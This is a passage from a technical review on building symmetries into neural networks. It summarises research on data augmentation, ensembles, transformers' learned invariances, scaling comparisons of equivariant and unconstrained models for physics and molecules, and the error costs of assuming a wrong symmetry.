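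Nordenfors and Flinth prove this for networks of any width and for every compact group, which includes all rotations but not shifts by unlimited distances. Their proof also covers the usual training procedure, in which each step uses a few examples with randomly chosen transformations. The theorem has two main conditions. The distribution of starting weights must be symmetric, as the standard Gaussian is, and the architecture must allow the transformed version of every network it allows. For quarter turns, convolutional networks with ordinary square filters satisfy the second condition, but one with a lopsided filter shape violates it because a turned filter no longer fits the permitted shape.

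Gerken and Kessel bound the number of members a finite ensemble needs to stay within a given deviation from the exact average. Halving the permitted deviation takes four times as many members. They tested ensembles on a small physics problem, predicting the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On random inputs far outside the training distribution, the predictions of single networks varied across the four orientations by about 82 per cent of a typical energy. For the averages of large ensembles of wide networks, the figure was 0.8 per cent.

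They also trained convolutional networks on rotated images of clothing and then showed them handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of orientations in which a network predicted the same class for a digit as when it was upright.

| Method | Out of 4 orientations | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with augmentation | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Ensemble of 100 with augmentation | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
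| Built-in rotation symmetry | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalization | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The ensemble matched the built-in symmetry for 8 and 16 orientations, where the built-in symmetry is itself inexact because of interpolation. When Gerken and Kessel tested random angles, the ensembles trained on 16 orientations kept the same prediction for more than 90 per cent of them.

These tests measure whether predictions are consistent across orientations, since a clothing classifier has no correct answer for a digit. An ensemble that labels a 4 as a handbag in all 16 orientations gets a perfect score. Even an exactly equivariant ensemble can be wrong on every input in an unseen orbit.

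The mirror-image argument also applies to Bayesian neural networks, the subject of *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), by Dong, Flinth and Gerken. A Bayesian network uses a probability distribution over weights in place of a single setting. It starts from a prior distribution, raises the probability of weights that fit the data, and averages the predictions of all settings in proportion to their probabilities. If the prior gives mirrored weights equal probability and the data contain every transformed copy, mirrored weights also fit the data equally well, so the updated distribution and the average prediction are both symmetric. Computing that distribution exactly is rarely feasible, and an approximation that concentrates on one setting of the weights can lose the symmetry, as one member of an ensemble does. Unless the calculation corrects for it, each augmented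 copy also counts as a new observation, and four rotated copies of one image make the network as confident as four independent images would.

### Transformers that go beyond the training range

The theorems require augmentation over the whole group. This is impossible for shifts and changes of scale, which have no upper limit, so some transformations always lie outside the training range. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, tested whether a single network extends a symmetry beyond its training range. They trained small two-layer transformers, with about 51,000 weights, to recognise ten categories of object from clouds of 1,024 points. The training data included only small transformations, and the test data included larger ones.

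| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0 to 90 degrees | 90 to 180 degrees |
| Shift (objects span −1 to 1) | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

They compared the transformer with Deep Sets and PointNet, two networks of about the same size that also ignore the order of the points. PointNet also contains a component that can learn to bring an object into a standard pose. All three networks coped with enlargement. Deep Sets extrapolated poorly on rotations and fell almost to random guessing on shifts. The transformer came close to PointNet on rotations, and on shifts it was slightly more accurate and much more consistent. Shifts were still the hardest case for every network. In a further test on molecules, the transformer similarly kept most of its performance outside the training range, except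 on shifts, where it lagged.

The three networks were trained on the same data, so the differences come from their architectures. Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined the trained transformers and found that they use a different mechanism for each symmetry.

Transformers handle rotations through their attention scores, which determine how much each point's description draws on every other point. The score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which rotations don't change. Other forms of B can also work, because attention converts each row of scores into shares that add up to 1, and these shares depend only on the differences within the row. In transformers trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention shares for new objects hardly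 changed when the objects were rotated.

The form of the score also suggests why a limited range of angles can be enough. For points in a plane, turning the whole cloud by an angle θ changes the score according to

c₀ + c₁ cos 2θ + c₂ sin 2θ

for some constants c₀, c₁ and c₂. If the score is constant between 0 and 90 degrees, c₁ and c₂ must be zero, and the score is constant at every angle. If it is only roughly constant, its variation over the full circle is at most twice its variation over the first 90 degrees. Training on part of the circle therefore controls the score on the rest. The trained transformers contain other steps, including a normalization before the scores, so this calculation covers only part of the network.

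For shifts, the transformers learned to use relative positions. Attention concentrated on a single landmark point in the cloud, often the same one for every shifted copy, and the layer's output opposed the original description, as it would if the layer were subtracting the landmark. For three points at 2, 5 and 9 on a line, subtracting the first gives 0, 3 and 7, even if all three points move by 100. The subtraction needs the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues removed this connection from a reduced model, it could no longer be both accurate and invariant.

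The method depends on choosing the same landmark before and after a shift. A rule such as "the point nearest the origin" picks 2 from the points 2, 5 and 9, but after a shift by −6 the points are −4, −1 and 3, and the rule picks −1, which was originally 5. A shift by u also changes the score differences within a row by an amount proportional to u, if we ignore normalization. This may be why shifts extrapolate worst.

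Layer normalization is mainly responsible for how the trained transformers handle enlargement. This standard component subtracts the average of a point's features and divides by their spread, so it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). The residual connection bypasses this step and so still carries information about size. In the trained transformers, the attention output was larger than the residual part, which reduced the residual part's influence.

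These mechanisms also support equivariant outputs. An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors, so if the weights are invariant and the vectors turn with the input, the sum turns too. Transformers trained to predict the direction of an object's surface at each point had fairly low errors inside and outside the training range. Santos-Escriche and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary. They haven't tested whether the mechanisms cause the invariance, for instance by disabling them in a full trained model. All their networks were small.

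Transformers didn't learn every symmetry this easily. In another experiment, they had to distinguish five shapes by properties such as the number of holes, which stretching and shearing preserve. They needed many more augmented copies to learn invariance to stretching than to learn invariance to rotations, shifts or enlargements, and they ended up less accurate and less invariant. On the object-recognition task, learning rotations and shifts together was also harder than learning either alone. The combined group has six dimensions instead of three, so the same number of copies covers it more thinly. Exact invariance to rotations and to shifts would guarantee invariance to their combinations, but learned invariances are only approximate, and their small errors can add up.

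### What reconciles the results

Perin and Deny's networks failed on a single pose missing from training, even though they had seen the same digit rotated 45 degrees to either side of it, while Santos-Escriche and colleagues' transformers handled rotations up to 90 degrees beyond their training data. Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of the difference in results.

The transformers received objects as lists of coordinates. A rotation multiplies every point by the same matrix, and attention compares points through products that can easily be made independent of that matrix. Few constants determine how such a product varies with the angle, so fitting them on one range also fixes them on the others. Perin and Deny's vision transformer applied attention to image patches instead. Turning an image moves the strokes to different patches and changes the pixels within each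 patch, and no simple product of two patches stays the same. Architecture also explains why the transformers' results differed from those of Deep Sets, which had the same coordinates and augmentation but no products between points. An ordinary network may therefore extend a symmetry that its design doesn't enforce, if the design makes the symmetric solution easy to reach. This isn't guaranteed, since Wang's ordinary world models were augmented over half the circle and still failed on the other half.

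The studies also differed in how pose related to the labels. Perin and Deny's data included upright images of nine digits but no upright 5s, so the upright pose was evidence against the right answer, like the copies of B in the four-input example. Santos-Escriche and colleagues withheld the same range of rotations from every category, so the unseen poses didn't favour any of them. Training a point-cloud transformer on nine categories in every pose and a tenth in only a few would show which of the two differences matters more.

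The results on augmentation are compatible because the theorems concern the average of many networks, while Moskalev and colleagues measured single networks, whose symmetry depended on the inputs. In Gerken and Kessel's experiments, single networks varied widely across orientations, but their average hardly varied.

With augmentation, as with a built-in symmetry, the designer supplies the symmetry. For augmentation, this means choosing the transformations and the label each copy gets. Moskalev and colleagues, for example, removed the 9s so that quarter turns wouldn't change a digit's correct label. The ensembles extended the chosen symmetry to new inputs, and the transformers extended it to larger transformations of the same kind. Of these networks, only Perin and Deny's had to learn from the labels that rotation didn't matter, and they failed to.

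## Does building in a symmetry still pay when data and compute are plentiful?

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on inputs that their training distribution could not produce, such as orientations outside a 90-degree wedge. A network doesn't learn what to do outside the wedge from more examples inside it. When the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, an ordinary network can also learn the right answers if it gets enough examples, and a built-in symmetry only reduces the number it needs. Researchers disagree about whether that reduction is worthwhile when examples and computing power are abundant.

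### How many examples a symmetry saves

Suppose a task has N equally likely inputs and a learner has only the labels in its training examples. After m random examples, a fraction of about e^(−m/N) of the inputs is still unlabelled. If the learner has a built-in group of k transformations that leave every label unchanged, and each orbit has k members, one example gives the labels of k inputs and the unlabelled fraction falls to about e^(−km/N). For 4,000 images and the four quarter turns, 1,000 examples leave 37 per cent of the images unlabelled with the symmetry and 78 per cent without it. Reaching 37 per cent without the symmetry takes 4,000 examples. So a built-in group of size k can reduce the data needed by a factor of up to k.

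Whether a symmetry gives the full factor of k depends on the data as well as the group. An image that looks the same after a half turn has only two distinct orientations under quarter turns, so its label gives the answer for two inputs instead of four. If a camera takes only upright photographs, the test images are upright too, and knowing the labels of other orientations doesn't reduce the number of labeled examples needed. The argument also assumes a learner that can't generalize in any other way, but real networks give similar answers to similar inputs.

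Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, worked out the exact gain for a learner that does generalize, a linear function of d numbers fitted to n examples by least squares. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, the labels carry noise of variance σ², and the true weights respect the symmetry. Orbit averaging then makes the fitted weights symmetric, as it turned (3, 1) into (2, 2) in an earlier example. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging lowers the expected test error by

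σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1)

where dim A is the number of independent directions that averaging removes from the weights. For a swap of two inputs there is one such direction, (1, −1).

With ten inputs, 31 examples and σ² = 1, n − d − 1 is 20, and the ordinary fit has an expected error of 10/20 = 0.5 on top of the noise. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all ten weights must be equal, so averaging removes nine directions and lowers the error by 0.45, to 0.05. The ordinary fit would need 211 examples to do as well, about seven times as many. If the only symmetry is that the sign of the first input doesn't matter, averaging removes one direction and the error falls to 0.45.

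The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula. All 3,628,800 reorderings of the ten inputs remove nine directions, but so do the ten reorderings that shift every entry by the same number of places. A group of two transformations, "do nothing" and "flip the sign of every input", removes all ten, because the only linear function it leaves unchanged is zero. So the factor of k is a rule of thumb that depends on the learner, and the gain in the linear case can be smaller or larger.

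More data shrink the difference between the errors of the ordinary and averaged fits but don't change their ratio. With 10,011 examples, the ordinary fit's error is 0.001 and the averaged fit's is 0.0001, still ten times smaller, though both are negligible for many purposes. The gain is largest when data are scarce. With five examples for ten inputs, averaging helps even if the labels contain no noise. If the true weights have length 1 and the inputs have variance 1, the shortest weights that fit the examples have an expected error of 0.50, and averaging them over all reorderings of the inputs lowers it to 0.29.

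Elesedy and Zaidi also prove that averaging a predictor's outputs over the group lowers its squared test error by exactly the average squared size of the part that averaging removes. This holds for any predictor, including a neural network, if the true function is symmetric and every transformed input is as likely as the original. A network that has already learned the symmetry on such data therefore gains nothing from averaging.

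### Shifts, and data that favour some poses

These results need a group over which one can average with equal weights, and data in which every pose is equally common. Unlimited shifts fail the first condition, and ordinary photographs fail the second. Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, drop both. They work with a PAC-Bayesian bound, a guarantee about a network whose weights come from a probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

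test error ≤ training error + √( (KL + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1) )

KL measures how far training has moved the distribution over networks from where it started. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.225 when the KL is 1,000 and 0.160 when it is 500.

Averaging each network to make it symmetric removes differences in the networks' asymmetric parts, so it can reduce the KL divergence between the two distributions but can't increase it. Beck and Ochs weight each transformation in the average by how often it occurs in the data for that orbit, a method that also works for shifts. If the true labels respect the symmetry and mild conditions hold on the loss and the group action, the averaged networks' expected test error is no higher than that of the originals.

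In eight experiments with rotated, shifted, rescaled and otherwise transformed data, the symmetric networks had a KL divergence 12 to 89 per cent lower than ordinary networks, and a bound on the error rate 10 to 34 per cent lower. But the bounds were loose. On small CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by random angles, the bound was 0.958 for a network whose actual error rate was 0.723. On CIFAR-100 the bound was 1.332, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The measured error fell by 1.5 to 5.3 per cent in five of the eight experiments, so a tighter bound often came with only a small practical gain. Beck and Ochs suggest that in some cases the ordinary network had already learned much of the symmetry from the data.

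### Colliding objects

Theory of this kind doesn't show what happens to large networks with long training runs. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* using simulated collisions, in which three to ten rigid objects fall and hit each other. The network is given the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts them at a third. The physics is the same after any rotation, shift or reflection, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

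They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which respects all these transformations because its layers carry geometric objects such as points, directions and rotations. Each triangular face of an object's surface was one token (one item in the transformer's input), and an average scene had about 5,500 tokens. Both networks ignored the order of the tokens and kept objects rigid by predicting a single movement for each, so the comparison concerned only the symmetries of space.

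In one series of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues fixed computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the training set from 2 million to 200 billion distinct tokens. With the smallest sets, the networks passed through the same data many thousands of times. The ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one there, but matched it when trained with augmentation. With the largest set, each network saw every example only once, so augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network was still ahead.

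The other series varied the computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations with practically unlimited data. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the test error L with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Computation grows in proportion to N × D, so for each budget there is a best split between a larger network and longer training. With the best split, the error falls as 1/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation and γ = αβ/(α + β).

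| | Standard transformer | Equivariant transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.909 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for training length, β | 0.379 | 0.734 |
| Exponent for computation, γ | 0.268 | 0.236 |
| 95 per cent interval for γ | 0.213 to 0.284 | 0.212 to 0.267 |
| Best change in model size for ten times the computation | × 2.0 | × 4.8 |
| Best change in training length for ten times the computation | × 5.1 | × 2.1 |

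The equivariant transformer had the lower error at every budget, by a factor of about 2. Because errors fall so slowly with computation, a factor of 2 is worth a lot. At an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The two values of γ are compatible, so the advantage neither clearly grows nor clearly shrinks with the budget. (Taken literally, the fitted curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations, but that is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, and the uncertainty in the exponents makes the crossing point meaningless.)

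The 13-fold reduction in operations may not make training much faster, however. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two of their models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. The equivariant network performs many small operations, which graphics processors handle less efficiently, so a slow implementation could cancel most of the reduction. The researchers expect better code to narrow the gap. The study also covers only one task and two architectures, and its largest runs used about a millionth of the computation they cite for the largest language models.

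### Does the advantage grow with scale?

For molecules, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in a symmetry grows with data and compute. They trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. All four architectures pass messages between neighbouring atoms, but they treat rotations differently.

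| Network | Information about geometry | Exponent for computation | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Relative positions, no rotation constraint | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN (a version with several vectors per atom) | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Vectors and higher tensors | 0.403 | 40% |

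According to these fits, each tenfold increase in computation widens the gap between the first network and the last by a factor of about 1.8. The exponents ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured GPU hours instead of operations, which partly answers the objection about slow code.

They also tried three ways of giving the plain network the symmetry without changing its layers. When they trained it for 100 passes over one per cent of the data, it overfitted without augmentation, but with augmentation it returned to its usual exponent of about 0.14. A training objective that added five randomly rotated copies of each molecule took six times as much computation and left the exponent unchanged. Averaging the predictions over rotations at test time lowered the error by a constant factor, but adding more rotations soon stopped helping. These results agree with those of Brehmer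 and colleagues on one point, that augmentation makes up for a lack of fresh data but doesn't make computation more efficient.

The two studies disagree on whether the gap widens, but they used different tasks and networks. Brehmer and colleagues matched their two transformers closely, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's four networks differ in much besides symmetry. Their plain network got worse with depth, while the equivariant ones improved up to 12 or 16 layers. eSEN's exponent also improved when its tensors had more indices, which does not change how symmetric the network is. Some of the growing advantage must therefore come from richer descriptions of how atoms are arranged, which such networks need to tell some arrangements apart. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the effect is surprisingly large for a symmetry that removes only three of the roughly 3n coordinates of a molecule with n atoms.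 They left out transformers, which were unstable in their tests, and canonicalization.

### AlphaFold without equivariance

The best-known argument against building in symmetry is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version, which ended in an equivariant module. This module gave each amino acid a local frame, meaning its own position and orientation. It compared amino acids through points in these frames, so that rotating the whole protein didn't affect the comparison, and then moved each amino acid relative to its own frame.

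In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model. During training, the network receives the true atom coordinates with noise added and learns to predict the originals. To predict a structure, it starts from random coordinates and removes the noise step by step. The network works directly on the coordinates, without local frames or equivariant layers, and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures.

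Abramson and colleagues had found that removing most of the old module's complexity from AlphaFold 2 had only a modest effect on accuracy. The old module also relied on frames and angles that suit chains of amino acids but are awkward for arbitrary molecules. The new system handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules as well as proteins. It predicted contacts between proteins more accurately than a specialized version of AlphaFold 2. On 428 structures of proteins with small molecules, it beat conventional docking programs, which start from the solved protein structure. The diffusion model also had a new tendency to generate compact structure in regions of a protein that have none. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by adding the older system's predictions to the training data.

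These gains don't measure the effect of dropping equivariance, because the rest of the network and the training data changed too. The task also tolerates imperfect equivariance unusually well. A protein sequence has no orientation, so the input can't be rotated, and any rotated copy of the correct structure is equally correct. The small-molecule test aligns the predicted and true binding pockets before scoring, so the prediction's overall orientation doesn't affect the score. If the noise-removing network treats two orientations slightly differently, it may produce two slightly different structures, and both can be acceptable.

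### Forces without equivariance

Symmetry errors matter more when a model predicts forces. If the predicted energy of an isolated molecule depends on its orientation, the model produces a torque that doesn't exist in nature, which will turn the molecule in a simulation. Even so, several recent models that predict energies and forces have no built-in rotation symmetry, including the PET, Orb and AllScaip families.

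Hänseroth and Dreßler scored many such models for equivariance under rotation. Most of those with the symmetry built in, such as MACE and NequIP, scored 1.000, and all scored above 0.98. PET, Orb and AllScaip scored close to 0.000. The UMA models and the versions of DPA-4 trained on the OMol collection of molecules scored between 0.65 and 0.91. The smaller version of MatterSim scored 0.90 and the larger one 0.82. Some models without built-in mirror symmetry had learned it to the limit of numerical precision and others failed the test, and the size of the training set didn't predict which.

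A score near zero shows that the symmetry is inexact, but it probably exaggerates the practical effect. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, say that unconstrained models often compete well with equivariant ones and, with simple augmentation, learn the symmetry approximately but to high accuracy. They then improved stability and accuracy by adding back only the minimum built-in structure that their diagnosis called for. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains a general-purpose transformer with an additional objective that encourages equivariant features inside the network.

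In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the lack of built-in symmetry harms the physical quantities that people compute with such models. A symmetric crystal should stay symmetric when a program relaxes it to its lowest energy, but with an unconstrained model it ends up slightly distorted. When they forced the crystal to stay symmetric, the leftover stress was too small to disturb the calculation of its vibrations. Without this constraint, the overall distribution of vibration frequencies was practically the same as in the symmetric case. They also point out that many conventional quantum-mechanical programs break rotation symmetry slightly because they use a grid fixed in space. Anyone who needs a smaller error can average the predictions over a set of rotations. Elesedy and Zaidi's result implies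 that if all orientations are equally likely, averaging over all rotations never increases the squared error.

### Choosing by the task

In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, an essay on models of molecules, Joshi (2025) says that equivariant networks are orders of magnitude slower to train than standard transformers on current hardware, because graphics processors are built for the large matrix multiplications that transformers use. A transformer therefore gets many more training steps within a fixed budget. Joshi expects this to favour transformers in diffusion models, where approximate symmetry is enough. He recommends equivariant networks for simulations and property prediction, where data are often limited and the symmetry has to hold.

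Joshi reports replies that weakened both halves of his argument. Mark Neumann and Tim Duignan, of the company that develops Orb, disputed his view that equivariant layers give a model its smooth, realistic energy, and Joshi conceded that the layers might not be needed for this. Erik Bekkers cited experiments in which equivariant diffusion models scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of weights. Joshi would rather compare them at equal computation or equal training time. The same issue is unresolved in the study of colliding objects, where the ranking depends on what is held equal.

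The dispute is almost entirely about rotations. As Joshi notes, the transformers and message-passing networks on both sides have the symmetry under reordering built in. Attention already has this symmetry, so it adds no computation to a transformer. The case for leaving a symmetry out is strongest when the layers that build it in are slow, and much weaker when it requires no extra computation.

### What scale changes for extrapolation

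A larger dataset helps a symmetric network extrapolate if it covers more orbits, the sets of inputs that the symmetry maps to one another. This requires a wider range of inputs, not just more of the same kind.

For an ordinary network, scale also makes augmentation more thorough, to an extent that depends on the group. Rotations form a compact group, which roughly means that a finite number of them comes close to all the others. Eighteen evenly spaced rotations of a picture put every angle within 10 degrees of one of them. Covering rotations in three dimensions equally closely takes more than 3,500, but a long training run can sample far more than that at random. With enough computation, augmentation can therefore leave no large gaps between the rotated copies of any training example. As the previous section showed, that doesn't make a single network symmetric on inputs unlike its training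 data.

Unlimited shifts have no such finite cover, and drawing them at random doesn't help, because no distribution makes all of them equally likely. If every one-metre stretch of an endless line had the same probability, the probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1. The same is true of enlargement, with each doubling of size in place of each metre.

Models of molecules avoid the problem by building this symmetry in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain network receives only the relative positions of atoms, and they also move every molecule's centre of mass to the origin, so augmentation only has to cover rotations. A network that receives absolute positions can still extend what it has learned to larger shifts, as the small transformers in the previous section partly did, but neither more data from the same range nor more computation guarantees that it will.

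## What happens when the assumed symmetry is wrong?

A network with a built-in symmetry keeps that symmetry even if the true function doesn't have it, and training can't change this. The resulting error depends partly on whether the data include inputs where the symmetry fails.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

A network that is invariant under half turns must give an image and its upside-down copy the same label. This is right for a printed 0, which is still a 0 upside down, but wrong for a 6, which becomes a 9. An upside-down 4 isn't any digit, and a dataset of upright digits doesn't contain it, so the data don't determine what label it should get.

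Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, named the three cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, then defined them separately for each input x and transformation g. (Dian Wang, the first author of both papers, is not one of the Wangs from earlier sections.) If t is the true function and the data can produce x, the network's equivariance at x under g is

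- correct if the data can also produce g·x, and t(g·x) = g·t(x)
- incorrect if the data can also produce g·x, but t(g·x) ≠ g·t(x)
- extrinsic if the data can't produce g·x

One network can have all three types at once on different inputs. The type also depends on the data. Photographing the digits from every side adds turned 4s with the label 4 to the dataset, which makes the half turn correct for them. Removing all the 9s, as Moskalev and colleagues did, makes the half turn extrinsic for 6s, because a turned 6 no longer matches anything in the data. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) applies the same classification to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

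### What a conflict in the data costs

An invariant classifier gives every orbit a single label. If some members of the orbit truly have another label, the classifier gets them wrong. Its best choice is the label with the most probability in that orbit, and it then loses the probability of all the others. Adding this up gives

error ≥ Σ over orbits [ P(orbit) − P(orbit's most probable label) ]

where the last term is the probability of drawing a member of the orbit that has that label. Wang and colleagues prove this bound in 2023 for continuous groups too, with an integral in place of the sum. A classifier with no restriction apart from the symmetry can reach it.

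In a small example with four inputs, the assumed symmetry swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, so an invariant classifier must give both inputs in each pair the same label. The first two inputs have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different correct labels. The classifier does best to give both the label of the second, which means it gets the first wrong. The third and fourth inputs have a total probability of 0.3 and share a label, so it can get both right. Its error is therefore at least 0.3, however many examples it is trained on.

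In a more realistic test, a network that was invariant under quarter turns and reflections was trained to read digits. Two quarter turns change a printed 6 into a 9, so the network must give both the same label. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, the network must get one of the two wrong, which limits its accuracy to 90 per cent.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | Invariant network |
|---|---|---|
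| Printed digits, all | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| Printed 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Printed 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 |
| Handwritten digits, all | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| Handwritten 6 | 98.0 | 93.7 |

The invariant network beat the limit on printed digits, probably because a 9 given a half turn differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts, which puts the two shapes on different orbits that are very close together. A handwritten 2 flipped vertically looks like a 5, and a 4 given a quarter turn and then a flip looks like a 7. Checking only half turns would miss both of these conflicts.

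For numerical outputs and squared error, the best single value for an orbit is the average of the true values on it, weighted by how often each input occurs. What remains is their variance, so

error ≥ Σ over orbits P(orbit) × (variance of t along the orbit)

If an orbit has two equally likely members with true values 2 and 6, an invariant model's best prediction is 4, with a squared error of 4. An equivariant model's outputs turn with the input, so its lowest possible squared error is the variance of the true outputs after each is turned back to a common pose, provided the transformations preserve length. If a steady wind pushes an object to the right with force 1, whichever of four ways the object faces, an invariant model fits this perfectly. Turning the four forces back to a common pose gives one in each direction. These average to zero, so an equivariant model's best prediction is no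 force, with a squared error of 1. The squashing force in Wang's world-model experiments created the same kind of conflict.

### How much data it takes for a small error to matter

The bounds don't contain the number of examples, so a false symmetry sets a floor that more data can't lower. But with few examples, a network without the symmetry may be even further from the truth. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, calculate where the two errors balance for a linear layer with d inputs and d outputs on a ring. An unconstrained layer has d² weights and a convolutional layer has d. With n examples and noise of variance σ², each weight adds about σ²/n to the expected error. They let the true map be a convolution of size 1 plus a part of size ε that no convolution can represent. The errors are then roughly

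convolutional: ε² + σ²d/n, unconstrained: σ²d²/n

and they are equal when

n = σ²d(d − 1)/ε²

With d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that the false symmetry stops being the better choice at 3,300 examples, and the measured crossing was at 3,357. With ε = 0.4, the predicted crossing is at 206 examples and the measured one was at 224. Halving the violation quadruples the amount of data for which the false symmetry is still the better choice. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and at ε = 0.8, the largest violation tested, the crossing came 36 per cent later than predicted.

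Small nonlinear networks behaved similarly. With ε = 0.4 and 800 examples, the symmetric network had an error of 0.024 and the unconstrained one 0.032. With 3,200 examples, the errors were 0.023 and 0.011. All these tests drew test inputs from the training distribution, so they measure how error depends on the amount of data, not how well the networks extrapolate.

Mohammad and colleagues show that building in only part of the symmetry, for instance only shifts by multiples of three places, is never the best choice if the violation has no structure of its own. A layer that respects k of the d shifts has d²/k weights, which add error in proportion to their number, and the error from the violation grows in proportion to 1 − 1/k. The total error is therefore linear in 1/k and lowest at one end, so either the full symmetry or none is best. (The paper calls the next correction to this line convex,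 but its formula is concave, which keeps the minimum at an end.) Partial symmetry does help when the true map has a smaller symmetry of its own. For a map that nearly respected four of the 12 shifts, the layer with those four was best from 80 to 2,500 examples.

### Averaging over the wrong rotations

These violations were small, but *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested a group that is wrong for the task. The inputs are points on a flat ring, and the label is 1 on n evenly spaced petals and 0 in the gaps between them, so turning a point by 360/n degrees never changes its label. Adly trained three kinds of small network, all the same size. One averaged its output over the n correct rotations of the input, one averaged over n rotations spaced at 0.7 times the correct angle, and one used no averaging. The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three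 of five runs reached 80 per cent accuracy.

| Petals | Correct rotations | No averaging | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached with 6,400 |

With three to eight petals, the network that averaged over the wrong rotations needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the one that didn't average. So averaging alone doesn't explain the advantage of the correct rotations.

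Averaging over the wrong angles explains much of the damage. For four petals, those angles are 0, 63, 126 and 189 degrees. Averaging the pattern cos 4θ over them shrinks it to 18 per cent of its height, because the copies mostly cancel, and the network has to make up the difference. The four rotations also don't form a group, since combining the last two gives 315 degrees, which isn't on the list. The network therefore isn't exactly invariant under any nontrivial rotation. A network that was exactly invariant under 63-degree turns would do worse. Thirty-five such turns add up to six full circles and 45 degrees, and a 45-degree turn exchanges petals and gaps. Half the points in every orbit would then be petals and half gaps, so the best possible accuracy under the bound would be that of guessing.

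This is a single-author preprint about one artificial task, with five runs per setting and training sets that double in size at each step. Adly calls the harm from wrong rotations the cleanest finding, but the confidence interval cited for it (0.79 to 3.26) is for how much faster the data requirement grows with the number of petals under wrong rotations than under correct ones. The corresponding interval for wrong rotations against no averaging (−1.93 to 1.48) includes zero. The counts in the table favour Adly's reading but don't establish it.

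The other findings are less certain. If n rotations reduced the data needed by a factor of n, the slope on Adly's logarithmic scale would be 1. The estimated slope was 1.28, but an interval that also accounts for variation between runs extends from −0.63 to 1.72. A rerun with finer steps gave −0.82, with a very wide interval. Adly chose this measure after seeing the first results and describes the study as exploratory.

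Adly also reports that augmentation failed. In the main run, a network trained with averaging over all n copies but tested on a single copy never reached 80 per cent with three or more petals. When its outputs were also averaged at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly, because the two computations are the same. Ordinary augmentation trains the output for each copy separately, whereas this network was trained only to make the average right, so its failure is weak evidence about augmentation in general.

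A group can also be wrong by being too large. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) includes a task on permutations of seven items whose label stays the same under any even number of swaps. The method in the paper could build in only the group of all reorderings, which also contains single swaps. The network stayed at a test loss of 0.69, the loss from guessing evenly between two labels, while the same network without the symmetry reached 0.28. If each single swap changes the label, then each orbit is split evenly between the two labels, and the bound explains the loss of 0.69.

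### Two tasks with the same training data

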